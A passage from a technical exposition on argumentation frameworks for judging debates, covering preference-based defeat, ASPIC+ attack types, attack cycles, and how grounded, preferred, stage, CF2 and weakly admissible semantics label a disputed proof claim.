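| missing | −0.6 | 0.51 |
| attack | −1.4 | 0.24 |

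With a threshold of one half, mistaking the support for an attack reverses the verdict. Labeling the argument about costs as an attack is also doubtful, because a tax can raise costs and still reduce emissions. That argument seems to oppose an unstated claim, that the government should introduce the tax. Without the attack, the final strength would be 0.82.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a real debate in which two links decided the prediction. The motion was to accept performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sports, and the system had to predict whether the side in favour would gain more audience support. That side won, gaining 19 percentage points while the other side lost 4. Two of the extracted arguments attacked objections to the claim that the side in favour would win. With those attacks in the graph, the claim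 had a strength of 0.5261, above the threshold of 0.5. Setting the weights of both links to zero lowered the claim's strength to 0.4918 and reversed the prediction. Across six debate datasets, the method was right in 78.41% of cases when the model rated each argument separately from its link to the argument above it, and in 76.72% when the model gave one combined rating.

Pirozelli and colleagues give linked premises an extra node in the graph, but identifying them is an optional step in their system. The benchmark datasets they considered don't mark convergent arguments, so they built a small dataset from a textbook. Even people who know the terms can confuse them. The paper's text defines linked premises as those that work jointly, but the caption of its example diagram calls such premises convergent. In the proof debate with $s_1$ in and $s_2$ out, treating linked premises as convergent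 would turn a win for the opponent into a win for the proponent.

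## Deciding which attacks succeed

An attack graph treats all attacks as equally strong, so in the proof debate the vague objection $c$ counts as much against the root claim $r$ as the definite counterexample in $a$. A judge may find some objections too weak to count. One transparent way to account for this is to record every attack along with the judge's comparisons of strength. An attack that succeeds after the comparison is a *defeat*, and the adjudicator labels the graph of defeats instead of the graph of attacks.

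### Comparing an attacker with its target

Amgoud and Cayrol (1998), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, define a *preference-based framework* as a triple $(A,R,\succeq)$. Here $A$ is a set of arguments, $R$ contains the attacks, and $y\succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as strong as $x$. The relation is reflexive and transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. Writing $y\succ x$ when $y$ is strictly stronger, we get

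$$x \text{ defeats } y \iff (x,y)\in R \text{ and not } y\succ x.$$

(Their paper uses "attack" and "defeat" the other way round.) An attack succeeds if the attacker is stronger than its target, if the two are equally strong, or if the judge can't compare them.

An argument's strength can depend on the reliability of its source, the certainty of its premises, legal rules that give priority to newer legislation, and the values that a decision would promote (Modgil, *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*).

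Suppose the judge of the proof debate finds $e$, "Step 4 relies on step 5", weaker than $d$, "Step 4 shows the divisor is positive", because the opponent never pointed to a line where step 4 uses step 5. Then $d\succ e$, and the attack from $e$ on $d$ fails. Nothing defeats $b$, $d$ or $e$, so all three are in. As a result, $a$ and $c$ are out and $r$ is in. The proponent wins a debate that the opponent won under all four classical semantics, although the judge expressed no opinion about $r$ or $c$.

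### Strength that depends on values

Bench-Capon's *value-based frameworks* base an argument's strength on the value it promotes. Such a framework is a tuple $(A,R,V,val,P)$, where $val$ assigns each argument a value from the set $V$, and each audience in $P$ has its own ranking of the values. For a given audience, $x$ defeats $y$ if $x$ attacks $y$ and the audience does not rank $val(y)$ above $val(x)$. An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension for every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension for at least one audience.

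In the vacation debate, "Go to Bali" might promote warmth, and the objection "Flights to Bali cost twice as much" might promote thrift. The objection succeeds unless the traveller ranks warmth above thrift. The passport objection, however, should succeed under every ranking, because a traveller without a passport can't go at all. Factual arguments therefore need a value of their own that every audience must rank first. In the proof debate, all six arguments concern correctness, so every attack succeeds and $r$ is out.

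*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments on whether ordinary people accept arguments as the framework's semantics prescribes. Participants departed from the semantics. They accepted an argument more readily the more important they thought the value it promoted, regardless of which attacks they perceived. A human judge may therefore favor an argument because of the value it promotes, even when an objection has defeated it.

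### Attacks that strength cannot block

Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, argue that the effect of strength should depend on the kind of attack. They work with ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and inference rules. Some of the rules are *defeasible*, meaning that they normally hold but have exceptions. ASPIC+ has three kinds of attack:

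- *Undermining* contradicts an uncertain premise.
- *Rebutting* contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible inference.
- *Undercutting*, like the objection about the sprinkler and the wet lawn, denies that a defeasible inference applies in the case at hand, without claiming that its conclusion is false.

A preference can normally block undermining and rebutting, but an undercut always succeeds. Modgil and Prakken reason that an undercut is itself a reason to prefer not drawing the inference, so a preference that overruled the undercut would contradict it. Anyone who disagrees with an undercut has to attack the undercutting argument. Attacks on premises that hold only in the absence of contrary evidence also succeed, regardless of the arguments' relative strength. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) still uses this definition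 of defeat.

The charge of circularity, $e$, looks like an undercut, because the opponent claims only that step 4 cannot establish that the divisor is positive, not that the divisor is zero or negative. If the adjudicator classifies $e$ as an undercut, the judge cannot dismiss it as weak, and the opponent wins after all. A judge who thinks the charge is unfounded would need an argument against it, such as $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5." If the opponent had instead said "The divisor is zero at $n=3$", that would be a rebuttal, and the judge could dismiss it for being weaker than $d$. In what follows, the adjudicator treats $e$ as an attack that the judge can dismiss as weak.

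ASPIC+ also requires the judge to compare an attacker with the part of the argument it attacks. Objection $c$ is that step 5 divides by zero. A judge who compares it with the whole proof might dismiss it because the other steps look careful, but those steps have no bearing on whether step 5 divides by zero. Modgil and Prakken show that comparing attackers with whole arguments can lead a judge to accept an argument while rejecting a step it depends on.

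### Two conflicting arguments, both accepted

Deleting the failed attack changes the accepted set to $\{r,b,d,e\}$, which contains both $d$ and the objection to $d$. The adjudicator has accepted both that step 4 rescues step 5 and that step 4 depends on step 5.

The same thing happens in an example from Amgoud and Cayrol's own paper. One argument attacks a second, the second attacks a third, and each target is stronger than its attacker. No attack succeeds, so Amgoud and Cayrol accept all three arguments and call the set conflict-free. Amgoud later argued in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that letting attacks on stronger arguments fail can lead to unintended results.

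Modgil and Prakken discuss a standard example in which an expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old says that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the expert's does not attack the child's, because its conclusion is about the price. The expert is more reliable, so the child's attack fails and the adjudicator accepts both arguments.

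Mutual attacks don't cause this problem. If two arguments attack each other and one is stronger, the stronger one still defeats the weaker, so no extension contains both.

Modgil and Prakken attribute the problem in the violin example to a missing argument. The expert's case includes a smaller argument, "This is a Stradivarius", which directly contradicts the child's claim and is stronger. Once the adjudicator adds it to the graph, it defeats the child's claim. Modgil and Prakken also require that an accepted set contain no attacks, even unsuccessful ones. They prove that this stricter requirement gives the same extensions as the usual one if the graph contains every argument the participants could construct and the preferences satisfy certain conditions.

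A debate transcript won't usually contain all those arguments. In the proof debate, nothing defeats $d$ or $e$, so a complete extension must contain both. The stricter requirement forbids accepting both, so no complete extension exists and the adjudicator has no verdict. Modgil and Prakken accept that imperfect reasoners will get imperfect results, but an adjudicator still has to name a winner.

### Reversing or keeping the attack

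Other researchers change what happens to the failed attack. In *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic use preferences to repair the attack relation, reversing a failed one-way attack so that the stronger argument defeats its attacker. In *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, Kaci, van der Torre and Villata (2018) proposed ignoring the preference and keeping the attack. In *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with deletion and with a combination, also due to Kaci and colleagues, that keeps the attack and adds its reverse.

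| Treatment of the attack from $e$ on the stronger $d$ | Resulting defeat | Label of $r$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | none | in | proponent, with $d$ and $e$ both in |
| reverse | $d$ defeats $e$ | in | proponent |
| keep | $e$ defeats $d$ | out | opponent |
| keep and add the reverse | each defeats the other | undecided in the grounded labelling | depends on the semantics |

The combination produces the altered proof debate, in which $d$ and $e$ attack each other. If that cycle had been on the record from the start, all four methods would have removed the weaker argument's attack, and the proponent would have won under every classical semantics.

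On a debate tree, deletion and reversal always give the same winner, so reversal removes the contradiction without changing the verdict. Suppose $x$ attacks a stronger argument $y$. In a tree, $x$'s only path to the root starts with this attack. Deletion removes the attack, and reversal replaces it with one from $y$ to $x$, which points away from the root. Either way, $x$ and the arguments beyond it can no longer affect the root's label.

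The two methods can produce different winners if the weak argument attacks a second argument. Suppose the adjudicator also draws an arrow from $e$ to $r$, on the grounds that a circular proof is not correct, and the judge does not rank $r$ above $e$. Under deletion, $e$ is still in and defeats $r$, so the opponent wins. Under reversal, $d$ defeats $e$, so the proponent wins.

Keeping the attack makes the judge's preferences irrelevant on a debate tree, because a tree has no mutual attacks. Kaci and colleagues see it as an advantage of this method that the sets of accepted arguments grow as the set of preferences grows. Zaninotto and colleagues prove a related result, that any labelling that is complete after the reduction was already complete before it, so the judge can choose among the outcomes that the attacks allow but can't create a new one.

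Reversal gives the judge much more power. In the original proof debate, ranking $d$ above $e$ makes all the proponent's claims in and all the opponent's out. Ranking $a$ above $b$ instead does the opposite. Zaninotto and colleagues show that, for each of the four methods, a computer can quickly check whether any consistent set of preferences would produce a given complete labelling. An auditor could use this test to check whether differences in strength could explain a judge's verdict.

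### How a judge's mistakes change the root's label

Take a single line of debate $x_0,x_1,\ldots,x_n$, where $x_0$ is the root claim and each later claim attacks the one before. Suppose all $n$ attacks should succeed, but the judge wrongly dismisses each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. (The rate is only an illustration, not a measured accuracy.)

The dismissed attack nearest the root determines the outcome, because nothing beyond it can affect the root. If $k$ attacks stand between the root and the dismissed one, the root is labelled in when $k$ is even and out when $k$ is odd. The root's correct label follows the same rule with $n$ in place of $k$, so the verdict is right when $k$ and $n$ are both even or both odd.

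With two attacks, the verdict is right if the judge dismisses neither, or if the judge dismisses the attack on the root:

$$0.9^2+0.1=0.91.$$

With three attacks, the verdict is right if all three stand, or if the attack on the root stands and the judge dismisses the next one:

$$0.9^3+0.9\cdot 0.1=0.819.$$

For longer lines, let $I_n$ be the probability that the root ends up in. The root is in unless the attack on it stands and $x_1$ is in, so $I_0=1$ and

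$$I_n=1-0.9\,I_{n-1}=\frac{1-(-0.9)^{n+1}}{1.9}.$$

| Attacks in the line | Correct label of the root | Chance that the judge's errors leave it right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | out | 0.900 |
| 2 | in | 0.910 |
| 3 | out | 0.819 |
| 4 | in | 0.837 |
| 5 | out | 0.753 |
| 10 | in | 0.691 |

As the line grows, $I_n$ approaches $1/1.9\approx 0.526$, regardless of who should have won. The outcome of a long line is therefore close to a coin toss, even with a fairly good judge.

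The line $r,c,d,e$ in the proof debate has three attacks. A judge who dismisses only the attack from $d$ on $c$ still reaches the correct verdict, because $e$ defeats $d$ and $c$ would have stood anyway. If the judge also dismisses the attack from $e$ on $d$, the verdict is still correct, but only because the two mistakes cancel out. On the full tree, $r$ is correctly out with probability

$$1-0.91\cdot 0.181\approx 0.835.$$

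That is slightly better than 0.819 because the judge may also wrongly dismiss $b$'s attack on $a$, and the failed objection about the lemma can then defeat the proof. These figures are the same for deletion and reversal.

### Comparisons that do not form a ranking

A judge who compares arguments two at a time may find $x$ stronger than $y$, $y$ stronger than $z$, and $z$ stronger than $x$. Amgoud and Cayrol rule out such cycles by requiring transitivity, and Zaninotto and colleagues also exclude them. *Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (2022) requires only that no argument be stronger than itself and that no two arguments each be stronger than the other.

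If the debate is a tree and the judge compares only arguments joined by an attack, some ranking of the arguments by strength always fits the judge's answers, because those pairs form no closed loop. In a ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, the judge might find every target stronger than its attacker, and no ranking fits those answers. Deleting the attacks on stronger arguments would then remove all three attacks, so all three arguments would be accepted. A consistent ranking would leave at least one attack in place.

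The adjudicator could instead ask the judge to rank all the arguments at once, which guarantees transitivity. But the experiments in *GRASP* suggest that such rankings are less reproducible. When six language models ranked the arguments in whole debates, the average agreement between their rankings was 0.31 to 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. When each model only scored how strongly one argument attacked another, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a ranking, agreement rose to about 0.62. These figures measure only whether the models agree, not whether their rankings are correct.

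### Judging attacks during or after the debate

If the judge rules on $e$ as soon as the opponent makes it, the opponent learns that the charge of circularity was too vague and can point to the line where step 4 uses step 5. If the judge waits until the end, a sound objection may fail only because of its wording. Early rulings also save work, since nobody needs to answer an attack that has already failed. Modgil imagines software for students that shows who is currently winning and which statements need a reply.

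But early rulings let debaters experiment. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds a bad attack with probability 0.1, and a debater may try ten rewordings. If the errors are independent, at least one version gets through with probability

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

A limit on repeated attempts would help, as would a rule that a new version must add a reason.

A judge who waits to compare strengths can read the replies first, but can also see that dismissing $e$ makes the proponent win. If the judge already favours one answer, they may choose whichever comparison produces it. The adjudicator can reduce this risk by showing each attack and its target to a judge who hasn't seen the rest of the graph, but this hides context that may matter.

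### Arguing to suit the judge

A debater who knows what the judge considers strong can win without better evidence. If the judge ranks detailed derivations above short assertions, the proponent can pad $d$ with algebra until $e$ seems weak by comparison. If the judge ranks arguments by the values they promote, a debater can present all their arguments as promoting the judge's highest value, so that only arguments promoting the same value can defeat them.

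A debater gains most by exploiting preferences that affect attacks on the root, $r$. If the judge treats strength as prior plausibility and finds $r$ more plausible than any objection, every attack on $r$ fails and the proponent wins without replying, so the judge's opinion before the debate decides the outcome. Strength should therefore measure how well a debater has supported a claim during the debate, not how likely the claim seemed beforehand.

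Exempting undercuts from preferences prevents some of these tactics but creates another. The opponent has a reason to phrase every objection as a denial that some inference applies, because the judge can't dismiss such an objection as weak. The proponent must then use a turn to answer each one, however flimsy.

Modgil and Prakken mention an alternative in which preferences are conclusions of arguments and may conflict. The record would then include the judge's reason for ranking $d$ above $e$, and the opponent could attack that reason by quoting the line of step 4 that uses step 5.

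## Cycles of attack and self-attacking arguments

A debater who has run out of new replies can repeat an old one. In the proof debate, the opponent says in $e$ that step 4 relies on step 5, and the proponent might respond by repeating $d$, that step 4 shows the divisor is positive. If the adjudicator gives this seventh statement its own node, the record is still a debate tree. If the adjudicator instead merges it with $d$ and keeps the new arrow, $d$ and $e$ attack each other, which gives the altered proof debate and its three complete labellings.

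### Unrolling the cycle

Suppose both debaters keep repeating themselves and the adjudicator treats each repetition as a separate statement. The line about the division becomes $r,c,d_1,e_1,d_2,e_2,\ldots$, where each statement attacks the one before. The objection about the lemma stays out because of $b$, so only this line matters.

| Last statement on record | Label of $c$ | Label of $r$ | Winner |
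|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | out | in | proponent |
| $e_1$ | in | out | opponent |
| $d_2$ | out | in | proponent |
| $e_2$ | in | out | opponent |

The evidence about the proof is the same in every row. The verdict alternates because cutting the line leaves its last statement without an attacker. That statement is therefore in, even though an opposing claim has already attacked an identical one.

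If the debaters never stop, the line has three complete labellings, just as the endless exchange of demands and justifications does. These labellings match the three labellings of the merged graph, so merging gives the adjudicator a finite record of the endless debate without favouring whoever spoke last.

### Merging repeated claims or forbidding them

The debate rules could instead forbid anyone to repeat a claim. The proponent then cannot answer $e$, so the opponent wins, even if $d$ and $e$ do count against each other. When two claims attack each other and have no other attackers, the debater who makes the first one loses the exchange, because the only way to answer the second is to repeat the first. In the proof debate, that debater is the proponent. If the pair had begun with one of the opponent's objections, the opponent would lose the exchange instead.

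Banning repetition and merging repeated claims both require someone to recognise paraphrases, and a language model can produce any number of them. Under either rule, a missed paraphrase enters the tree as a new reply. Mistaking a new reply for a repetition is worse under a ban, because the ban removes the reply from the record, while merging keeps its attack.

Merging has its own drawback, because it gives a losing debater an easy way to avoid defeat. In the original debate $r$ is out, but if the proponent repeats $d$ and the adjudicator draws an arrow from $d$ to $e$, the grounded label of $r$ becomes undecided. Before drawing the arrow, the adjudicator should check that the repeated claim answers the objection. "Step 4 shows the divisor is positive" does not answer "Step 4 relies on step 5" unless it comes with a derivation that avoids step 5. Without one, the adjudicator can merge the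 nodes but omit the arrow, so $r$ stays out.

### Even and odd cycles

Suppose several arguments form a ring, each attacked only by the one before it. If any of them is labelled in or out, the labels must alternate all the way round. A ring of even length can alternate in two ways, which gives two stable labellings, and there is also a labelling that leaves every argument undecided. The labels in a ring of odd length can't alternate all the way round, so every argument must be undecided. There is then no stable labelling, and the only preferred extension is empty. The same is true of an argument whose only attacker is itself, since it is a ring of length one.

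When an odd ring of attacks is unrolled into a tree, copies of the same claim get different labels. Let $x$ attack $y$, $y$ attack $z$ and $z$ attack $x$. A line of debate that starts with $x$ continues $x_1,z_1,y_1,x_2,z_2,y_2,\ldots$, and if $x_1$ is in, then $z_1$ is out, $y_1$ is in and $x_2$ is out. So $x$ is accepted in one place and rejected three statements later. This is impossible once the copies are merged, because one node can have only one label. In an even ring, copies of a claim are an even number of steps apart, so they always have the same label.

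Every finite attack graph without odd cycles has a stable labelling. To prove this, we take a group of arguments that can all reach one another by following attacks and that no argument outside the group attacks. If the group is a single argument, we accept it. Otherwise, we pick any member and split the group by whether the chains of attacks from that member to each argument have even or odd length. No argument can have both kinds of chain, because adding a path back to the start would turn one of them into an odd closed chain, and every odd closed chain contains an odd cycle. Every attack within the group therefore runs between the two halves. If we accept one half and reject the other, each accepted argument has only rejected attackers, and each rejected argument has an accepted attacker. We then reject everything else that the accepted arguments attack, remove all the labelled arguments,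 and repeat with the rest.

The converse is false, because an attack from outside can break an odd ring. If an unattacked argument attacks $y$, then $y$ is out, $z$ is in and $x$ is out.

If every claim in a two-party debate belongs to one debater and the debaters attack only each other's claims, every cycle alternates between them and so has even length. By the theorem, such a record always has a stable labelling, however often the debaters repeat themselves. An odd cycle can appear only if one claim attacks another on the same side, for example when a debater uses objections that conflict with each other.

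### Three reviewers and a fourth

Suppose the opponent quotes three reviewers of the proof:

- $x$: "The proof is wrong, and the second reviewer never read it."
- $y$: "The proof is wrong, and the third reviewer never read it."
- $z$: "The proof is wrong, and the first reviewer never read it."

The three reports form a ring, and each attacks the root claim $r$. The only complete labelling leaves all four arguments undecided. If a fourth reviewer's report joins the ring, there are two preferred labellings. In each, two of the reports are accepted and $r$ is out. Adding a fifth report to the ring makes $r$ undecided again.

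Baroni and colleagues report that John Pollock, a pioneer of computational argumentation, found this dependence on parity problematic. They add that in some settings it is more appropriate to treat cycles alike whatever their length. It seems odd that a proof's acceptance should depend on whether the number of reviewers disputing one another is even.

In *Dilemmas and paradoxes*, Bench-Capon (2016) defends treating even and odd cycles differently. He interprets an even cycle as a dilemma, which offers two coherent positions to choose from, and an odd cycle as a paradox, which offers none. He argues that the behaviour of preferred semantics fits this reading.

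The interpretation fits a self-contradictory sentence better than it fits the reviewers. The first reviewer could be right and the third mistaken about who read the proof, without any paradox. The ring has no stable labelling because the record contains no accepted reason to reject the third report, but such a reason may still exist.

### A sentence that attacks itself

For a second test, suppose the proponent claims $r$ and the opponent replies with $x$, "No statement in this transcript can be trusted." The reply attacks both $r$ and itself. Grounded, preferred and semi-stable semantics leave both arguments undecided, and stable semantics allows no labelling. At the end of his 1995 paper, Dung mentioned this graph as a topic for research, since $r$ should arguably be acceptable if its only attacker defeats itself.

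In an AI debate, an opponent who benefits from undecided verdicts could easily use this sentence against any proof. When the sentence, $x$, is added to the full proof debate, it attacks every claim on record, including itself, and no other argument attacks it. Under grounded and preferred semantics, all the arguments then become undecided, even $b$, which nobody had challenged.

The adjudicator could delete self-attacking arguments before labelling the graph, but the three reviewers' reports would remain, since none of them attacks itself. *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation* (Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, 2020) points out that a semantics Pollock proposed in 1987 had the same limitation, because it handled self-attack but not longer odd cycles.

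### Leaving as little as possible undecided

Semi-stable semantics starts with all complete labellings and discards any whose set of undecided arguments strictly contains that of another. Both tests have only one complete labelling, so $r$ remains undecided.

The main objection is that an irrelevant cycle can settle a real dispute. In the altered proof debate, $d$ and $e$ attack each other. Suppose the opponent adds a nonsensical argument $w$ that attacks itself and that $e$ also attacks. If $e$ is in, $w$ is out and every argument has a definite label. If $d$ is in, $e$ is out and $w$ stays undecided. Semi-stable semantics therefore keeps only $\{b,c,e\}$, and the opponent wins by refuting an argument it added itself. Stable semantics gives the same result. This violates directionality, the formal criterion that an argument's label may depend only on arguments that can reach it through attacks.

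Stage semantics, which Bart Verheij introduced in 1996, also minimises the undecided arguments, but it drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. The procedure is:

1. List all conflict-free sets.
2. For each set, find its *range*, which consists of its members and everything they attack.
3. Keep the sets whose range is not strictly contained in another's.

In the reviewer test, $\{x\}$ has the range $\{x,y,r\}$, and $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$ also have ranges of three arguments. The range of $\{r\}$ is only $\{r\}$. Stage semantics therefore has the three extensions $\{x\}$, $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$, and $r$ is out in all of them. In the self-attack test, $\{r\}$ is the only non-empty conflict-free set, so $r$ is in.

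Baroni and colleagues explain stage semantics as ignoring as little information as possible to obtain a stable labelling. Sometimes this means ignoring the wrong argument. In their example, an unattacked argument attacks a second, which attacks a third, which attacks itself. One stage extension contains the unattacked argument, but another contains only the second argument, because accepting it defeats the third.

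A debater could exploit this too. Suppose the proponent won the original proof debate with $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5", and $w$ is a nonsense sentence that attacks itself and that $a$ also attacks. The extension $\{r,b,d,f\}$ leaves only $w$ undecided. But $\{a,d,f\}$ leaves only $b$ undecided, so stage semantics also allows this extension, in which $r$ is out. The opponent has revived a refuted objection about the lemma by making it attack a meaningless sentence.

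### One group at a time

CF2 semantics prevents later nonsense from affecting earlier disputes by working through the graph in the direction of the attacks:

1. Divide the graph into groups of arguments that can reach one another by following attacks.
2. Take a group that no argument outside it attacks, and choose a conflict-free set in it that cannot grow without creating a conflict.
3. Remove the group and everything else that the chosen arguments attack.
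4. Divide the remaining graph into groups again, and repeat until no arguments are left.

Each sequence of choices gives one extension. In the reviewer test, the ring is the first group, and the choices are $\{x\}$, $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$. Each choice removes $r$, so CF2 rejects $r$ in all three extensions. In the self-attack test, the first group contains only $x$. Its only conflict-free set is empty, so nothing removes $r$, and CF2 accepts $r$.

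CF2 treats rings of three and four reviewers alike, since $r$ is out in both cases. It also keeps the whole grounded extension in every outcome, so it never drops an unattacked argument. But it can accept an undefended argument. When $x$ is in, $z$ attacks it and no accepted argument attacks $z$.

This freedom has worse effects in a ring of six arguments $a_1,\ldots,a_6$, each of which attacks the next. The ring has two stable extensions, $\{a_1,a_3,a_5\}$ and $\{a_2,a_4,a_6\}$. As Baroni and colleagues point out, CF2 adds $\{a_1,a_4\}$, $\{a_2,a_5\}$ and $\{a_3,a_6\}$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ both attack a claim $r$, then $r$ is out in both stable extensions, because each contains one of the attackers. But $\{a_3,a_6\}$ contains neither attacker, so CF2 allows an outcome in which $r$ is in. In that outcome $a_6$ defeats $a_1$, the only attacker of $a_2$, yet $a_2$ is not accepted.

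A later variant, stage2 semantics, keeps the group-by-group procedure but chooses the conflict-free sets with the widest range within each group. In the ring of six, it allows only the two stable extensions. Every preferred extension is part of some CF2 extension, but it need not be part of any stage2 extension.

### Ignoring attackers that cannot be accepted

Baumann and colleagues keep the idea of defence but require it only against attackers that have some chance of acceptance. For a set $E$ of arguments in a graph $G$, the *reduct* $G^E$ is the graph that remains after removing $E$ and everything $E$ attacks. The set $E$ is *weakly admissible* if

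1. $E$ is conflict-free, and
2. no attacker of $E$ belongs to a weakly admissible set of $G^E$.

The definition is recursive, but every non-empty $E$ leaves a smaller graph, so the recursion ends if the graph is finite. The empty set is always weakly admissible because it has no attackers. *Weakly preferred* extensions are the weakly admissible sets that are not contained in a larger weakly admissible set.

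The test for $\{r\}$ removes $r$, which leaves only the self-attacking sentence $x$. Since $x$ can't belong to a conflict-free set, $\{r\}$ is weakly admissible. Baumann and colleagues prove that deleting self-attacking arguments never changes which sets are weakly admissible.

For the three reviewers, removing $r$ leaves the ring. The set $\{x\}$ is not weakly admissible there. Removing $x$ and the argument it attacks, $y$, leaves only $z$, which now has no attacker. So $\{z\}$ is weakly admissible in the reduct, and $z$ attacks $x$. The same reasoning excludes $\{y\}$ and $\{z\}$ in the ring. None of the attackers of $r$ can be accepted, so $\{r\}$ is weakly admissible and $r$ is in.

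CF2 gives the opposite verdict, because one reviewer always survives and any one of them is enough to reject the proof. Under weak admissibility, no reviewer can survive, so their attacks do not count. If an unattacked fourth party shows that the second reviewer is unreliable, both approaches reject $r$, because $y$ is then out and $z$ becomes acceptable. CF2 is safer here for a judge who must avoid approving false proofs, because one of the reviewers may have found a real error, and their attacks on each other do not show that the proof is right.

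Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, compares weak admissibility with a stricter alternative called cogency. To test for cogency, we compare two sets in isolation. One beats the other if it can defend itself against its rival but the rival can't defend itself in return. A set is cogent if no other set beats it. Bodanza proves that every cogent set is weakly admissible but that the converse fails. The counterexample is a ring of three arguments, one of which also attacks a fourth. In the reviewer test, $\{x\}$ beats $\{r\}$, $\{z\}$ beats $\{x\}$, and so on round the ring, so only the empty set is cogent and nobody wins. With the self-attacking sentence, $\{r\}$ is cogent.

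Weak admissibility also has practical disadvantages. The weak counterpart of the grounded extension may not be unique, and Baumann and colleagues give an example with two that share no arguments. In such cases, the adjudicator has no single cautious labelling to fall back on. Deciding whether a set is weakly admissible is also PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends the idea to arguments built from explicit assumptions and rules.

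### Answering one consistent attack at a time

In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) suggest that a proponent should only have to answer attacks that an opponent could consistently maintain. In the simplest version, a set $A$ is *statically tenable* if, for every finite conflict-free set $B$, there is a conflict-free set $C$, which may depend on $B$, that contains $A$ and attacks every member of $B$ that attacks $C$.

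The self-attacking sentence cannot belong to any conflict-free $B$, so $r$ survives it. But the opponent can consistently cite the first reviewer alone. Only $z$ attacks $x$, and the proponent can't use $z$ because $z$ is also an argument that the proof is wrong. So $r$ is not tenable in the reviewer test.

The proposal differs most from the others when the objections conflict with each other and so do the replies. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Two witnesses contradict her, but their accounts also contradict each other. A third witness refutes the first and a fourth refutes the second, but the third and fourth contradict each other too. Preferred semantics rejects her claim in both labellings, because no consistent set of arguments refutes both accusers. Under tenability her claim stands, since she has an answer to whichever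 accuser the opponent believes.

In the full version, the debaters take turns extending their positions, may never withdraw a claim, and must defend what they have said. This suits debates in which an opponent switches between incompatible objections. But it also lets a proponent win without a single account that answers every objection, which may not satisfy a judge who wants an explanation as well as a verdict. Andrews and colleagues note that no labelling of arguments as in, out or undecided can represent such a defence.

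### Verdicts on the root claim

The altered proof debate contains only an even cycle, and most of the semantics agree on it. They disagree on the two tests with odd cycles.

| Semantics | $d$ and $e$ attack each other | Three reviewers attack $r$ | Self-attacking $x$ attacks $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Preferred | in once, out once | undecided | undecided |
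| Stable | in once, out once | no labelling | no labelling |
| Semi-stable | in once, out once | undecided | undecided |
| Stage | in once, out once | out in all three | in |
| CF2 | in once, out once | out in all three | in |
| Weakly preferred | in once, out once | in | in |
| Tenability | tenable | not tenable | tenable |

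## Skeptical and credulous acceptance, and floating conclusions

Preferred semantics gives the altered proof debate two labellings, and each debater wins one of them. The adjudicator still has to turn this list into a decision about $r$. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, considers three policies for a reasoner who faces several extensions:

- Pick one extension arbitrarily and accept what it supports.
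- Accept whatever at least one extension supports.
- Accept only what every extension supports.

Horty thinks an arbitrary choice between extensions is sensible in everyday life, where people often settle on one coherent view of a conflict. But it is a poor rule for judging debates, because two adjudicators could apply the same semantics to the same graph and name different winners.

Credulous acceptance, which needs only one favourable extension, gives everyone the same list of accepted arguments, but those arguments can conflict. In the altered debate, the list includes both $r$ and $c$, the objection that defeats $r$. Horty suggests a weaker reading, on which there is good reason to believe each of them. Under this reading, credulous acceptance no longer determines whether the adjudicator should accept the proof, but it does show that a debater can defend the objection without contradiction.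 An adjudicator who selects proofs for an expert to check could send on every proof with a credulously accepted objection. This standard is easy to meet, since an objection passes if it doesn't attack itself and it attacks all its attackers back.

Certifying an answer requires a stricter standard. An adjudicator can require that the claim be accepted in every preferred extension, so that it survives however the open conflicts are resolved, or that it belong to the grounded extension, so that its defence doesn't depend on resolving them at all. The two standards agree on the altered debate, but they can disagree when opposite resolutions of a conflict both lead to accepting the claim.

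### Two objections that conflict

Suppose two reviewers examine a proof of ten steps, and the record contains only the root claim $r$, "The proof is correct", and their objections:

- $o_3$: "The first error is in step 3."
- $o_7$: "The first error is in step 7."

A proof can have only one first error, so the objections attack each other, and both attack $r$. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded labelling leaves all three undecided, and the winner then depends on which debater had to establish their case. The preferred extensions are $\{o_3\}$ and $\{o_7\}$, and $r$ is out in both labellings. An adjudicator who consults every preferred labelling therefore rejects the proof.

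Each objection also implies that there is an error. This claim is a *floating conclusion*, meaning that every extension supports it, but by different and conflicting arguments.

The conflict comes entirely from the word "first". If the reviewers had written "Step 3 is wrong" and "Step 7 is wrong", neither objection would attack the other, and $r$ would be out under all four classical semantics. Irving and colleagues want a debater to commit to where the first mistake is, so merging two such debates can produce this graph.

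Under grounded semantics, an extra objection can help the proof. With $o_3$ alone, $r$ is out. Adding $o_7$ makes $r$ undecided, and it stays undecided even if ten reviewers name ten different steps. Under preferred semantics, $r$ is out in every labelling, however many reviewers disagree about which step is wrong. This is a good reason not to use the grounded labelling alone when several opponents attack the same answer.

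### Accepting an argument and accepting its conclusion

Baroni and colleagues treat the choice of arguments and the choice of conclusions as separate steps, so rejecting an argument doesn't amount to rejecting its conclusion. In one of their examples, an argument for a claim $p$ relies on the absence of any case for $p$, so it attacks itself. The only stable extension leaves this argument out but still supports $p$, because it contains another argument for $p$.

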